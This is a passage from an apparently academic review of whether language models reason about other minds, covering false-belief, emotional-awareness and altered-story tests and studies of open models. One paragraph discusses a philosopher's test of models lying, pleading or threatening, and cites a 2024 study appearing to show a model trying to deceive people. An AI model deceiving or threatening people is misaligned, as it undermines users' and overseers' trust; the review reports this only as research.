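In early 2023, Elyoseph, Hadar-Shoval and colleagues gave ChatGPT a written test called the Levels of Emotional Awareness Scale (*ChatGPT outperforms humans in emotional awareness evaluations*, 2023). The test describes 20 emotional situations, such as a phone call from a doctor about a mother's death, and asks how the people involved would feel. Answers that mention only bodily sensations score low. The highest scores go to answers that describe several feelings and distinguish one person's mixture of feelings from the other's.

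ChatGPT scored 85 out of 100 in January and 98 with a newer version in February. In a French sample of 750 people, men averaged 56 and women 59. ChatGPT also scored 24 out of 25 on five situations that Elyoseph and colleagues invented. Two psychologists rated how well its original answers fitted the situations, giving them an average of 9.8 out of 10. *Capacity of Generative AI to Interpret Human Emotions* (Elyoseph, Refoua and colleagues, 2024) later reported scores of 97 for both GPT-4 and Google's chatbot Bard.

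These scores are less impressive than they look. For the phone call, ChatGPT listed shock, disbelief, grief, sadness and possibly anger or guilt. The scale rewards this variety, so a system could score well by listing every feeling that people commonly report after a bereavement, without working out what this particular person would feel. The psychologists' ratings show that the lists were plausible, but the situations contained few details that could have made a plausible answer wrong.

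The scale also normally asks people how they themselves would feel. Elyoseph and colleagues replaced "you" with "human", reasoning that ChatGPT can't have or report feelings of its own. This change removed the part of the test that concerns a person's own experience.

The results support the claim that GPT-4 reasoned about mental states. Kosinski's tasks and the variants of the faux pas test support this best, because GPT-4's answers usually changed when the character's information changed. None of the written tests can show that a model feels anything, because a system that felt nothing could write the same answers as one that felt grief.

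### Tests that models now pass

By the end of 2023, the best models no longer scored below people on several of these tests. The clearest case is standard false-belief stories, on which Strachan and colleagues found nearly perfect scores for both models and people. On the emotional awareness scale, a score of 97 leaves almost no room for improvement. GPT-4 already scored higher than people on hints, irony and strange stories.

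Broader tests at that time still showed a gap between models and people. *ToMBench* (2024), which covers tasks ranging from persuasion to unexpected outcomes, reported overall scores of 75.3 per cent for GPT-4 and 86.1 per cent for people. GPT-4 did better than people on the false-belief part, but *ToMBench* warns against concluding from success on particular tasks that a model has a humanlike theory of mind.

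All these scores come from models released in 2023 or earlier. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (August 2026), a review of the research, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues write that models often match or beat people on story-based tests, although they also cite failures on altered versions. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task* (November 2026), Sahin, Webb and Frankland take it as established that models solve false-belief tasks and investigate how.

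A test that everyone passes can still be valid. Most adults would pass Maxi's story, and nobody takes this as a reason to doubt that they understand false beliefs. But the standard stories can no longer show whether one model is better than another, or whether a model's understanding goes beyond a five-year-old's.

### Whether text is too thin

Some people object that text leaves out too much. Ruth can see Nadia put down her fork, while a model receives and produces only words. Van Dijk and colleagues agree that people's observable behaviour is much richer than a model's.

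Psychologists often give people written tests too. Strachan and colleagues' participants read the same questions as the models, and Street and colleagues' participants could answer only "true" or "false". If a person can show through such a test that she understands what one character knows about another, the format alone is no reason to dismiss a model's correct answer. Goldstein and Levinstein make a similar point about action. They imagine a person who can act only by producing text, and see no reason why that person couldn't have beliefs and desires.

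This reply doesn't make the two cases equal, because psychologists can also test people in other ways. Van Dijk and colleagues point out that few tests of children's theory of mind rely on language alone. They also mention people with aphasia, who may have lost much of their language but can still reason about other minds, so psychologists can study that reasoning separately from language. With a model that only reads and writes, every test of reasoning is also a test of language, and it is hard to know how much an answer depends on regularities in the wording.

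Models that accept pictures can also be tested on faces. In their 2024 study, Elyoseph and colleagues used a test that shows 36 photographs of people's eyes and asks which of four words best describes what each person is thinking or feeling. GPT-4 got 26 right on its first attempt and 27 on its second, about the same as the average adult. Bard got 10 and then 12, which is not significantly better than guessing, although it had matched GPT-4 on the written scale. Evidently, a model can write well about feelings and still be bad at recognising them in a face. This is no great problem for descriptive mentalizing, since a person who reads faces badly may still reason well about someone's feelings once they are described to her. But it is a good reason not to generalise from written tests to other ways of understanding people.

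*Do large language models have a theory of mind?* (Pang, Pang and colleagues, 2025), a letter responding to Kosinski, recommends the approach that researchers have taken with animals and young children. Those researchers couldn't settle the matter with a single test either, so they gradually ruled out other explanations and combined several kinds of evidence.

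## The view that right answers do not show how they were reached

Kosinski thought his results left only two options. Either models that pass false-belief tests have theory of mind, or the tests never measured theory of mind, and psychologists have misread children's answers for decades. In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) rejects this dilemma. He thinks a test can be valid for people even if a machine can pass it without the ability the test is meant to detect.

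### A robot in front of a mirror

*Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) illustrates this with the mirror test. An experimenter puts a red dot on a child's forehead and shows her a mirror. If she touches her own forehead instead of the reflection, the experimenter concludes that she recognises herself. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever its camera detects a red dot. The robot would pass, but nobody would conclude that it recognises itself, or that the test is useless for children, who don't follow the engineer's rule.

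A test's construct validity is the degree to which it measures what it is meant to measure. The robot example shows that this depends on who takes the test. A four-year-old who says that Maxi will look in the cupboard has probably never heard the story before, while a model may have processed it hundreds of times. Ullman adds that children learn from far less language than models do, and that their minds are probably built differently from models.

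Hu and colleagues distinguish two meanings of the claim that a model has theory of mind. It may mean that the model gives the answers people give (behaviour-matching), or that it also reaches them by the kind of process people use (computation-matching). They think most of the positive evidence concerns behaviour, while critics usually ask about computation, so both sides can be right.

A program could answer multiplication problems by looking them up in a table. If someone added the correct product each time it failed on a new pair of numbers, its score would keep rising, but it would never learn to multiply. Ullman therefore thinks a single failure can be more informative than many successes. If a program correctly answers a hundred problems like 3 × 7 but cannot answer 213 × 261, it has probably memorised the easy ones, and it would be misleading to say that it is 99 per cent of the way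 to multiplying.

Hu and colleagues want researchers to focus on computation. But a pocket calculator multiplies correctly without working the way a person does with a pencil, and a model could similarly reason about beliefs by a process unlike ours. A model therefore need not compute as people do to reason about minds, but behaving like people on a few familiar tests is not enough to show that it reasons about minds.

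### A machine with every answer on file

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined an extreme lookup table, a machine that stores every sensible typed conversation of a certain length. When someone types a message, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way as the current one and types the next line. It would seem as intelligent as any person, but all the intelligence would belong to the people who wrote the conversations. Ullman cites Block in arguing that we judge intelligence partly by the process behind the behaviour. It would be rude to ignore a shopkeeper who said "have a nice day", but not a machine by the shop door that played a recording of it.

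Block's machine shows that sensible answers don't logically guarantee intelligence, but it is a poor description of any real system because its list would be far too long to store. If ten sensible words could come next at every point, there would be 10<sup>100</sup> sensible messages of a hundred words, compared with roughly 10<sup>80</sup> atoms in the observable universe. A language model with a trillion adjustable numbers could store only a tiny fraction of them. When it replies sensibly to messages that nobody has written before, it must be generalising in some way.

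A model may still generalise in a way that has nothing to do with minds. "Name the first place the story mentions" is a short rule, and it gives the right answer to millions of versions of Maxi's story. In an example from Hu and colleagues, Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom. A model could correctly say that Anne will look in the kitchen just because forks are usually in kitchens. So a model's limited size rules out Block's list but not shortcuts like these.

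### Imitation as a rival explanation

The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Jeremy Pober make a related argument about consciousness. They think we should assume by default that aliens who behave in sophisticated ways are conscious. But they don't extend this assumption to a machine designed to copy the outward signs of human consciousness, because the design explains the signs whether or not the machine is conscious.

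In Undark's *The Ethical Puzzle of Sentient AI* (2023), the philosopher Jonathan Birch calls a similar difficulty the "gaming problem". An essay published by YFile (2023) explains that scientists who study animals look for many different markers of sentience. A crab that guards an injured leg hasn't read about pain, so its behaviour is some evidence that it feels pain. But a language model has learned from trillions of words to imitate people who feel pain. If it shows the markers, we still have to ask whether it is sentient or has just learned to persuade us, a question also raised in Built In's *Testing for Sentience in AI*.

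The same reasoning applies to text about minds, because training on human explanations makes a model likely to write similar ones whether or not it can reason about minds. Suppose a model would write a plausible paragraph about a jealous brother 98 per cent of the time if it reasoned about minds and 96 per cent if it only imitated people who do. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.02, and twenty such paragraphs, treated as independent, would multiply the odds that the model reasons about minds by only about 1.5. One such paragraph from Sarah the chimpanzee would have been very strong evidence, because nobody had trained her on human explanations.

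*Perfect AI Mimicry and the Epistemology of Consciousness* (2025) defends the opposite view. It argues that if a machine behaved exactly like a person in every interaction, anyone who treated it differently would have to rely on something other than its behaviour, which could only be a metaphysical commitment. But a system's training history is an ordinary fact, and it is a good reason for doubt. A teacher who learns that a student saw the exam in advance can discount the mark without any metaphysics. She still has no reason to conclude that the student is ignorant, so she should set a new exam.

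Testers can use new questions to check a model's reasoning about beliefs, but not its reports of feelings. Nothing in a conversation can show that "I feel sad" is the wrong answer. But a model can be wrong about where a character in a new story will look for an object, and a plausible style won't help it choose between a cupboard and a drawer. The mimicry argument is therefore strong against fluent talk about minds but much weaker against correct answers to questions designed to defeat imitation.

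### Changing one detail

Ullman tried to design such questions by altering Kosinski's stories. In the original story about Sam and the bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", GPT-3.5 completed a sentence about what she believes is in the bag. It gave "chocolate" a probability of 99 per cent. Ullman then made the bag out of transparent plastic so that Sam could see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 still gave "chocolate" a probability of 95 per cent.

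GPT-3.5 made the same mistake when Sam couldn't read, and even when she had filled the bag and written the label herself. Some of its answers also depended on trivial features of the text. In one version, Sam is delighted to have found the transparent bag, and the model is asked what she loves eating. It preferred "popcorn", but switched to "chocolate" when Ullman accidentally typed an extra space before one of the sentences.

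Ullman's most revealing change was to a story in which Mark moves John's cat from a basket to a box. In the changed version, both men leave and return, and the model is asked where Mark thinks the cat is. Mark put it in the box, but GPT-3.5 gave "basket" a probability of 99 per cent. The correct answer doesn't require knowing about plastic or labels, so the most likely explanation is that the model had learned that people in such stories look in the wrong place.

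Ullman tested one model on a few examples. Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2023), in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, made similar changes systematically and concluded that models have some theory-of-mind abilities but not robust ones. Their title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to people's unintentional cues. In their stories with transparent containers, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each answered correctly 18.8 per cent of the time.

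Sahin and colleagues cite an even more dramatic result from 2025. Melanie Sclar and colleagues used a program to generate stories with varying combinations of people entering, leaving, talking and moving things. On the stories the program selected for difficulty, GPT-4o was right 9 per cent of the time and Llama-3.1-70B was never right. These scores show that failures were easy to find, but not how often the models would fail on ordinary new stories, because the program was searching for failures.

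### What a wrong answer shows

A model that gets an altered story wrong may be unable to reason about beliefs, or it may have missed something else. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, tried to find out which by adding a few words at a time to 14 of the stories about transparent containers. In one, Anna reads the label "jam" on a transparent container of ice cream and is delighted, and the model has to say which of the two she loves eating. GPT-4 answered each version 20 times.

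| What the added words tell the model | GPT-4's correct answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing added | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside the container | 20% |
| She looks at the container after reading the label | 40% |
| She looks at it and recognises what the label says | 27% |
| She looks at it and visualises what is inside | 56% |
| She looks at it and recognises what is inside | 90% |

GPT-4 improved most when the story stated that Anna recognised the contents, so Pi and colleagues think it had failed to infer recognition from looking. It evidently didn't need the story to state that people can see through transparent containers. Adding the sentence about recognition made the stories no more similar to the familiar version, which counts against the idea that GPT-4 relied only on familiar wording.

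However, the successful sentence supplies much of the answer. Once the story includes the fact that Anna recognises the ice cream, a model no longer has to infer what she knows, only how her knowledge explains her delight. Pi and colleagues consider the inference about what she knows a crucial part of theory of mind. They conclude that GPT-4 did more than match patterns but was less reliable than people.

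*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) points out that models trained only on language have never seen a transparent bag. This can't be the whole explanation, since people born blind have never seen one either and still understand a good deal about what others can see.

When Strachan and colleagues gave altered versions of these stories to 757 people, the participants also failed on half of them. Hu and colleagues note that the models still did significantly worse, but the participants' mistakes undermine the assumption that anyone with theory of mind would find the changes trivial. The participants may also have stuck to the familiar script or overlooked what "transparent" implied.

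The wording may also be misleading. Hu and colleagues discuss one of Shapira's stories, in which a hard drive contains audio files but is "confusingly" labeled as containing video files. An engineer's boss tells her to ignore the label, so she should believe that the files are audio. But the word "confusingly" may lead a reader to expect somebody to be confused. We also generally assume that people mention things because they matter, and developers train chatbots to be cooperative, so a model may give too much weight to a label that the story mentions repeatedly.

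A failure counts less against a model the more often a system that tracks beliefs would fail in the same way. Suppose a system that relies on familiar wording gets the transparent bag wrong 80 per cent of the time. If a system that tracks beliefs would get it wrong only 5 per cent of the time, one wrong answer divides the odds that the model tracks beliefs by 16. If the story is so odd that such a system would get it wrong 40 per cent of the time, the same answer only halves the odds. This is why Hu and colleagues want testers to measure people's performance instead of assuming it is perfect, and to include control questions about things like transparency.

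### Newer models

Ullman expected that later models might pass his tests without settling the question, and he admitted that publishing the stories would help them pass. A company can train its model on the examples that exposed a weakness, much as someone might add 213 × 261 to the lookup table. Hu and colleagues call this "training away" and recommend testing open models that nobody is still updating.

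de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, avoided the published examples by writing new stories based on Ullman's ideas. They tested GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek's R1 and Grok-3-mini, all of which can reason in writing before they answer. The models did well on most of the stories, including one about a see-through shoebox full of toys with "Nike shoes" on the label.

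The models failed on two other stories. In one, Adu puts a flower on a chest and goes to school. Lin moves it onto a suitcase and leaves, and Adu comes back into the room. According to de Haan and colleagues, Adu will look for the flower on the suitcase because it is in plain view. Every model answered "the chest", and the summary of Claude's reasoning described the story as "a classic false belief task". In the other, Lin moves the flower from a transparent bag to an aquarium, and only GPT-5 got even partial credit.

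De Haan and colleagues suggest that people solve these stories by picturing the room, which the models can't do. But the models handled the see-through box, and the intended answers are questionable. The story about the chest says that Adu doesn't know what happened while he was away, but unlike Ullman's version, it doesn't say that he looks around. As he comes through the door, he may well think the flower is still on the chest. De Haan and colleagues didn't give the stories to people, so nobody knows how many would have said "suitcase". The failures are therefore weak evidence against the models.

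Written reasoning seems to help, since Claude made more mistakes when de Haan and colleagues switched it off. In one story, Jake puts toys in a shoebox and labels it "Nike shoes" himself. Without written reasoning, Claude said Jake would believe the box contained shoes, but it corrected itself when asked why. De Haan and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had the ability but didn't use it reliably. Another explanation is that the question suggested that the first answer was wrong, since Claude began its second reply by agreeing that they were right to question it.

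They also reproduce scores that Hyunwoo Kim and colleagues published in 2025, which show why testers need stories in which the character's belief is true. The stories are rewritten from an earlier set based on the false-belief task. OpenAI's o3-mini can do more or less reasoning before it answers.

| Model | Correct when the belief is false | Correct when the belief is true |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.5% | 80.5% |
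| o1-preview | 100% | 36% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 62.5% | 65.5% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5% | 28.5% |

When o3-mini reasoned more, it became almost perfect on questions about false beliefs but much worse on questions about true ones, as if it increasingly assumed that the characters were mistaken. Anyone who had tested it only on false beliefs would have thought it had mastered the task. More reasoning doesn't always lower true-belief scores, since another model, o1, improved from 37 to 49 per cent.

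All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the best models of late 2026 may not make the same mistakes. Models had already improved a good deal by 2025, when several passed a new version of the transparent-container story that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had usually failed.

### The same standard for people

Psychologists have similar doubts about the tests they give to people. De Haan and colleagues describe two requirements that François Quesque and Yves Rossetti proposed in 2020 for tests of theory of mind. Such a test should require people to attribute a mental state that differs from their own, and they should not be able to pass it using only a simpler process.

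Several familiar tests don't clearly meet both of these requirements. Someone can match a photograph of a person's eyes to the word "worried" by recognising a typical expression, without considering how that person's view of things differs from their own. Maxi's story meets the requirement about a different mental state, because the child taking the test knows where the chocolate really is. But the child can also pass by using a simpler rule, that people look for things where they last saw them, so the story alone doesn't meet the other requirement.

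If the tests measured a single ability, people who did well on one would usually do well on the others. Katherine Warnell and Elizabeth Redcay checked this in *Minimal coherence among varied theory of mind measures in childhood and adulthood* (2019) and found that the scores were only weakly related. Unreliable tests could explain part of this, since random errors weaken correlations. The rest may be because theory of mind isn't a single ability. Strachan and colleagues describe it as a connected set of ideas that people combine to explain and predict what others do.

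A good score on one theory-of-mind test poorly predicts scores on the others, for models as well as people. LLaMA2-70B did better than people on the original faux pas test but worse on irony, hints and strange stories. If "theory of mind" covers several abilities, it makes more sense to ask which of them a model has than whether it has theory of mind.

Nobody concludes from these problems that people can't mentalize, because we also see people keep secrets, plan surprises and comfort one another outside experiments. But the problems do make it unfair to demand that every correct answer from a model come from reasoning about beliefs. Most adults know 7 × 8 by heart, and they probably answer many questions about other people from habit too. Their ability to work out the answer when habit would mislead them matters more, and it is reasonable to test models for the same ability.

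### Whether models can learn about causes

The philosopher Justin Tiehen thinks that language models can't reason about minds, however well they do on tests. *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts* (2026) starts from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's claim that nobody can learn what causes what from statistical associations alone.

Tiehen's example comes from church records in Murcia, Spain, for the years 1600 to 1836. The chance of rain on any day was 71 per cent higher if the church there had held prayers for it during the month before. The prayers might have caused the rain. The economists who studied the records think instead that people prayed during droughts, and that in this region a long dry spell made rain more likely to follow. In Pearl's notation, the records show that

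$$P(\text{rain} \mid \text{prayer}) > P(\text{rain})$$

but they can't show that

$$P(\text{rain} \mid do(\text{prayer})) > P(\text{rain})$$

where "do" means that someone intervenes and makes the prayer happen, whatever the weather has been. The same records fit both explanations. To choose between them, a learner has to intervene or already know something about causes.

Tiehen's next premise is that language models learn only statistical associations and start without any assumptions about causes. If so, they can't understand causation. He then adopts theory theory and takes our theory of other minds to be causal, with principles such as "fear causes flight". A system that doesn't understand causes can't understand such principles, so it has no concept of fear or belief. Tiehen also concludes that models can't assert anything. In his view, a speaker who asserts something intends the listener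 to form a belief, and a model without the concept of belief can't intend that.

His explanation for models' test scores is that the words for mental states appear in the text models read. People can't see one another's mental states and have to infer them as hidden causes of behaviour, but a model that reads "Joanna is crying because she is in pain" can learn how "crying" and "pain" go together without inferring anything hidden.

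Tiehen acknowledges that several of his argument's premises are controversial. Simulation theorists would reject his account of theory of mind. The premise about how models learn is also doubtful, because text contains more than passive records like those from Murcia. Medical journals report what happened when researchers gave a drug to randomly chosen patients, and people on repair forums write that they replaced a fuse and the radio worked. Human readers often learn about causes from such reports. Tiehen could reply that they can do so only because they already understand what a cause is.

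In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023), Andrew Lampinen and colleagues trained simple AI agents to imitate recordings of an expert who first experimented and then used the results to reach a goal. In new situations, the agents could experiment for themselves and discover causal links that had never appeared in their training. A language model could also apply such a strategy after seeing a few worked examples with explanations. The tasks were simplified, but the results show that a system can learn from passive data how to find causes, provided it can later act.

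Many current models can intervene in Pearl's sense. For example, a model that writes software can change a line of code and run a test to see whether the error disappears. Developers also train models by having them attempt problems and rewarding the attempts that succeed, so their training no longer consists only of other people's text. Pearl's claim about passive data therefore doesn't rule out such systems learning about causes. A neural network may also start with some useful assumptions, since its design makes some patterns easier to learn than others.

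Models also do well on questions about causes within the mind. The BigToM benchmark tests whether they can follow the steps from what a character sees to what the character believes and does. In the scores that de Haan and colleagues reproduce, every model got between 93 and 100 per cent right on a corrected version. Tiehen could also attribute these scores to associations between words, but if he can explain any correct answer that way, no written test could count against his view.

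He says he would change his mind if models constantly lied, pleaded or made threats to get what they want. He argues that a model that understood people should use that understanding in this way, and he sees little sign of it. He concedes that a 2024 study by Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues, which appears to show a model trying to deceive people, may be relevant. His test assumes that a model has goals that lies and threats would serve. A model that mostly wants to answer the user's question, or wants nothing at all, would have little reason to threaten anyone, even if it could predict how frightened they would be.

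## Whether exposure to language is enough to produce reasoning about beliefs

Suppose that a model trained only to predict text says Maxi will look in the cupboard when he missed the move and in the drawer when he saw it. By Kosinski's dilemma, either the model reasons about beliefs or the test doesn't require such reasoning. *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?* (Trott, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes who would draw each conclusion. People who judge minds by behaviour would say the model reasons about beliefs. People who are sure that a system without a body or a social life can't do so would say the test doesn't require it, so a better score would widen the disagreement.

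Trott and colleagues do not endorse either of these conclusions or Ullman's alternative. They point out that if someone rules out reasoning in models from the start, no behaviour could settle whether models reason.

A system that learns only from text could still reason about beliefs, just as someone can learn chess entirely from books and still play well. Experiments on exposure to language therefore can't decide by themselves whether a model reasons about beliefs. They can show whether a system needs anything besides text to give answers that depend on what characters believe, and what mistakes it makes when it has learned from little else.

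### How language helps children

Children whose parents talk more about minds tend to understand minds better later. *The Construction of Self in Relationships* cites a study in which mothers' use of words for desires and thoughts with their three-year-olds predicted the children's theory-of-mind scores at four. Sehlstedt, Hansson and Hjelmquist (2024), in *The longitudinal relations between mental state talk and theory of mind*, found similar relations in 80 children between the ages of three and five. Parents who talk this way may also differ from others in other ways, so the talk may not be the cause.

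*The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning* argues more specifically that a grammatical construction gives children a way to represent a false belief, which is hard to do with a mental picture. With verbs of speaking and thinking, a true sentence can contain a false one. "Miriam said that she baked the bread" can be true even if Miriam never baked any, whereas "Miriam relaxed after she baked the bread" is true only if she did. Three-year-olds have trouble with this construction. If a woman said she found her slipper, but it was really a mouse, they answer "a mouse" when asked what she said she found.

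The paper's own study followed 258 children aged three to five for several months. Their understanding of such sentences was the main direct predictor of their final false-belief scores, although vocabulary and the ability to suppress a tempting answer also contributed indirectly. In a Mandarin study that the paper cites, training on sentences with verbs such as "say" improved children's false-belief reasoning. But children learning Cantonese don't seem to need the grammar first. *Language and cognitive function in children* adds that mastering the grammar may be a sign that a child is ready to reason about false beliefs rather than the cause of that readiness.

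Deaf children provide stronger evidence, because many have hearing parents who don't sign, and so go without fluent conversation for years. Meristo and Surian (2025), in *Deafness, Hearing Loss and the Development of Mental State Reasoning Skills*, describe a study of 34 deaf children who had learned to sign late. At an average age of nine, they passed an average of 1.4 out of three false-belief tasks. Eleven deaf children who had signed with a deaf relative at home passed 2.7, and hearing four-year-olds passed 2.5. The two groups of signers had similar nonverbal intelligence, and their teachers rated their language skills about equally. Deafness therefore can't explain the delay. The late signers had probably missed years of conversation about thoughts and other things that nobody can see or point to.

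Brain scans also show the delay. According to *Reduced neural selectivity for mental states in deaf children*, the right temporoparietal junction responded less selectively to stories about minds in children who were first exposed to sign language up to seven years late.

*Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding* concerns deaf adults who had never learned an established language and communicated with gestures of their own. They could work out what another person saw, and they passed a test about a photograph that no longer matched the scene. But they did not understand false beliefs, despite a lifetime of watching people interact.

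Language clearly matters a great deal for children, but *Theory of Mind and Reading Comprehension in Deaf and Hard-of-Hearing Signing Children* suggests that even good sign language may not be enough without the right kind of interaction with parents. Nobody can raise a child on text alone, so studies of children can't separate the effect of words from that of the people who say them. Studies of language models can come much closer to doing so.

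### The wine in the garage

Trott and colleagues wrote 12 stories like Maxi's. In one, David puts wine in the garage and goes out for snacks. While he is away, Marta moves the wine to the fridge. David then comes home and wants it. In another version, David watches Marta move the wine before he goes out. The passage ends with either "David thinks the wine is in the" or "David goes to get the wine from the", and the model or person has to supply the next word.

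Each story had 16 versions, for a total of 192 passages. The researchers varied David's knowledge, the final sentence, which place they mentioned first, and which they mentioned last. They mentioned both places equally often. A system that always named the place mentioned last would be right half the time.

A model doesn't have to write anything for researchers to score it. They can read off the probability it gives to each place and calculate

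$$\log_2\frac{p(\text{start})}{p(\text{end})}$$

where "start" is the place where the object began (the garage) and "end" is where it finished (the fridge). A positive number means that the model favours the garage, a negative number means that it favours the fridge, and each step of 1 doubles the ratio. The table shows invented probabilities for four versions of the passage. The remaining probability goes to other words.

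| Where David is during the move | Final sentence | p(garage) | p(fridge) | Log-odds | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Away | "thinks" | 0.64 | 0.08 | 3 | Yes |
| Away | "goes to get" | 0.20 | 0.40 | −1 | No |
| Watching | "thinks" | 0.40 | 0.20 | 1 | No |
| Watching | "goes to get" | 0.08 | 0.64 | −3 | Yes |

This model gets two of the four right, no better than guessing, but its probabilities do depend on what David saw. With either final sentence, the log-odds are 2 higher when he is away, so the garage becomes four times as likely relative to the fridge. The model also has a strong bias towards the garage whenever the sentence contains "thinks", which hides its sensitivity to David's knowledge. A model can therefore be sensitive to beliefs without being accurate about them, so both are worth reporting.

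Trott and colleagues found that GPT-3, in a version OpenAI released in 2022, was sensitive to what the character knew and favoured the correct place in 74.5 per cent of the passages. People chose it 82.7 per cent of the time. The researchers recruited 1,156 people online, each of whom read one passage, but kept only 613, mostly because the others misremembered where the object was at the start or end. Among everyone who named one of the two places, accuracy was 73.1 per cent, slightly below GPT-3's. The exclusions make sense, since someone who has lost track of the object can't show what they understand about the character's beliefs. But GPT-3's score covers all 192 passages, although it passed both memory checks on only 86 per cent of them, so comparing its score with the 82.7 per cent somewhat favours people.

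The researchers also tested whether the patterns GPT-3 had learned could account for people's answers. They predicted each person's choice from GPT-3's log-odds and from features such as the order of the places, then added whether the character had seen the move. This improved the prediction considerably, which would not have happened if GPT-3 had already captured the full effect of the character's knowledge on people's choices.

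OpenAI had also trained this version of GPT-3 to follow instructions, which weakens its result as evidence about what exposure to text alone can produce. When the researchers let the models choose any next word, this version was right 73.4 per cent of the time, compared with 60.4 per cent for a version of the same size without that training.

### Forty-one open models

Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, gave the same passages to 41 open-weight models, which anyone can download and examine. Fourteen, or 34 per cent, were sensitive to the character's knowledge. Average accuracy was 56.4 per cent, and the best models, versions of OLMo 2 with 13 billion parameters, matched GPT-3's 74.5 per cent. They included the base version, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions, so its score supports the claim about text better than GPT-3's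 does.

Some of the other 27 models may have been sensitive but gone undetected, because the researchers used a strict statistical threshold to account for the many tests they ran, and they had only 12 stories. Some of the models were also very small, with as few as 14 million parameters. Accuracy rose by about 8 percentage points with each tenfold increase in size. In a supplementary test, all seven larger models, most with 70 billion parameters or more, were sensitive.

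None of the 41 models fully accounted for the effect of the character's knowledge on people's answers. Adding that knowledge to each model's log-odds improved the prediction of those answers. The character's knowledge also changed people's choices much more than it changed any model's. The best model's log-odds explained 26 per cent of the variation in people's answers from passage to passage. That variation reflects every difference between the passages, so the figure doesn't measure how much of the effect of beliefs the model explained.

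Trott and colleagues infer that people may rely on something beyond the statistics of language, such as social interaction or an innate ability. This is plausible, but the models' failure to match people doesn't establish it, because the text may contain enough information for a better learner to do so.

### What the word "thinks" does

Both people and models were more likely to choose the original place when the final sentence said that David "thinks" the wine is somewhere. This may be because of how people use the verb. If Alex believes that Bo went to the shop, and a friend knows that Bo did, the friend will usually say that Alex "knows" it. Saying that Alex "thinks" it suggests that the friend is unsure or that Alex is wrong. A reader who has picked up this pattern may expect David to be mistaken even if he watched Marta move the wine.

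The effect on people fell almost exactly in the middle of the range for the 41 models. Text can evidently teach a system to respond to "thinks" about as strongly as people do. Since people have this bias too, it doesn't show that a system can't reason about beliefs.

In some models, however, the bias hides nearly every other influence on their answers. In *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026) gave the passages to 17 open models and examined OLMo 2 in detail. The table uses their accuracy scores to show how often each size of OLMo 2, after its main training on text, chose the original place. A perfect model would always choose it when the character was away and never when the character was watching.

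| Character during the move | Final sentence | 1 billion parameters | 7 billion | 13 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Away | "goes to get" | 25% | 4% | 54% | 83% |
| Watching | "goes to get" | 23% | 0% | 10% | 25% |
| Away | "thinks" | 29% | 56% | 94% | 98% |
| Watching | "thinks" | 25% | 31% | 81% | 65% |

When the prompt uses "thinks", the 13-billion-parameter model gets 94 per cent of false-belief stories right by naming the object's original place. But it gives the same answer 81 per cent of the time when the character watched the object being moved, so testing only false beliefs makes the model look better than it is. It distinguishes the two cases much more clearly when the prompt uses "goes to get".

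Kouwenhoven and colleagues conclude that larger models do better on false beliefs but worse on true ones, and argue that it is fair to credit a model with theory of mind only if it does equally well on both. This is a sensible standard for reliability, but it understates what the larger models have learned. As the models get bigger, they become more inclined to choose the original place, but their choice also depends more on what the character saw. Averaged over the two final sentences, the gap between how often they choose the original place when the character was away and when the character was watching grows from 3 percentage points in the smallest model to 46 in the largest.

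Across the 17 models, training to follow instructions partly corrected the errors on false beliefs with "goes to get". Training to reason in writing made those errors worse and also lowered scores on true beliefs. A similar problem seems to affect o3-mini, which did much worse on true beliefs when it reasoned more.

Kouwenhoven and colleagues also tested whether the wording itself was responsible. In the 7-billion-parameter model, they measured how internal activity differed between the "thinks" and "goes to get" versions of 11 stories, then added that difference while the model processed the twelfth. When the passage used "goes to get", adding the difference pushed the model towards the original place, much as the word "thinks" does.

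They found none of the 192 passages in the training data of the models whose data they could search. Memorised answers therefore can't explain the results, although the data probably included many other stories about people who don't see an object being moved. The stereotype that "thinks" signals a mistake could have come from those stories, ordinary uses of the verb, or both.

### What the models learn first

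Researchers can also follow a model through its training, because some developers publish copies saved at different stages. Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, compared OLMo 2 with Pythia, an older family of models. The Pythia models had trained on about 300 billion tokens, and the OLMo 2 models on roughly 4 to 5 trillion.

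Pythia stayed around chance on the false-belief passages even at 12 billion parameters, and so did the smallest OLMo 2 model, despite the large amount of text it was trained on. Only the 7- and 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 models improved, and only late in training. Model size and volume of text both seem to matter, and neither was enough alone. The two families were also trained on different data, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of volume. The late improvement within OLMo 2 is better evidence that volume matters.

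Kouwenhoven and colleagues found that the 7-billion-parameter model scored above 80 per cent on a broad test of English grammar within 25 billion tokens of training. It needed at least 300 billion to stay above chance on the false-belief passages. This fits the idea that learning grammar helps a model learn to reason about beliefs, but it also shows that a model can handle most of English grammar long before its answers reliably depend on what a character believes. The grammar test covered 67 kinds of construction, so its overall score doesn't show exactly when the model mastered sentences with "thinks that".

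Later training also helped. The 13-billion-parameter model improved most on passages where David has a false belief and "goes to get" the wine. Rivière and colleagues consider these the best test of mentalizing, because neither the facts nor the word "thinks" points to the right answer. But the bias caused by "thinks" remained when David's belief was true.

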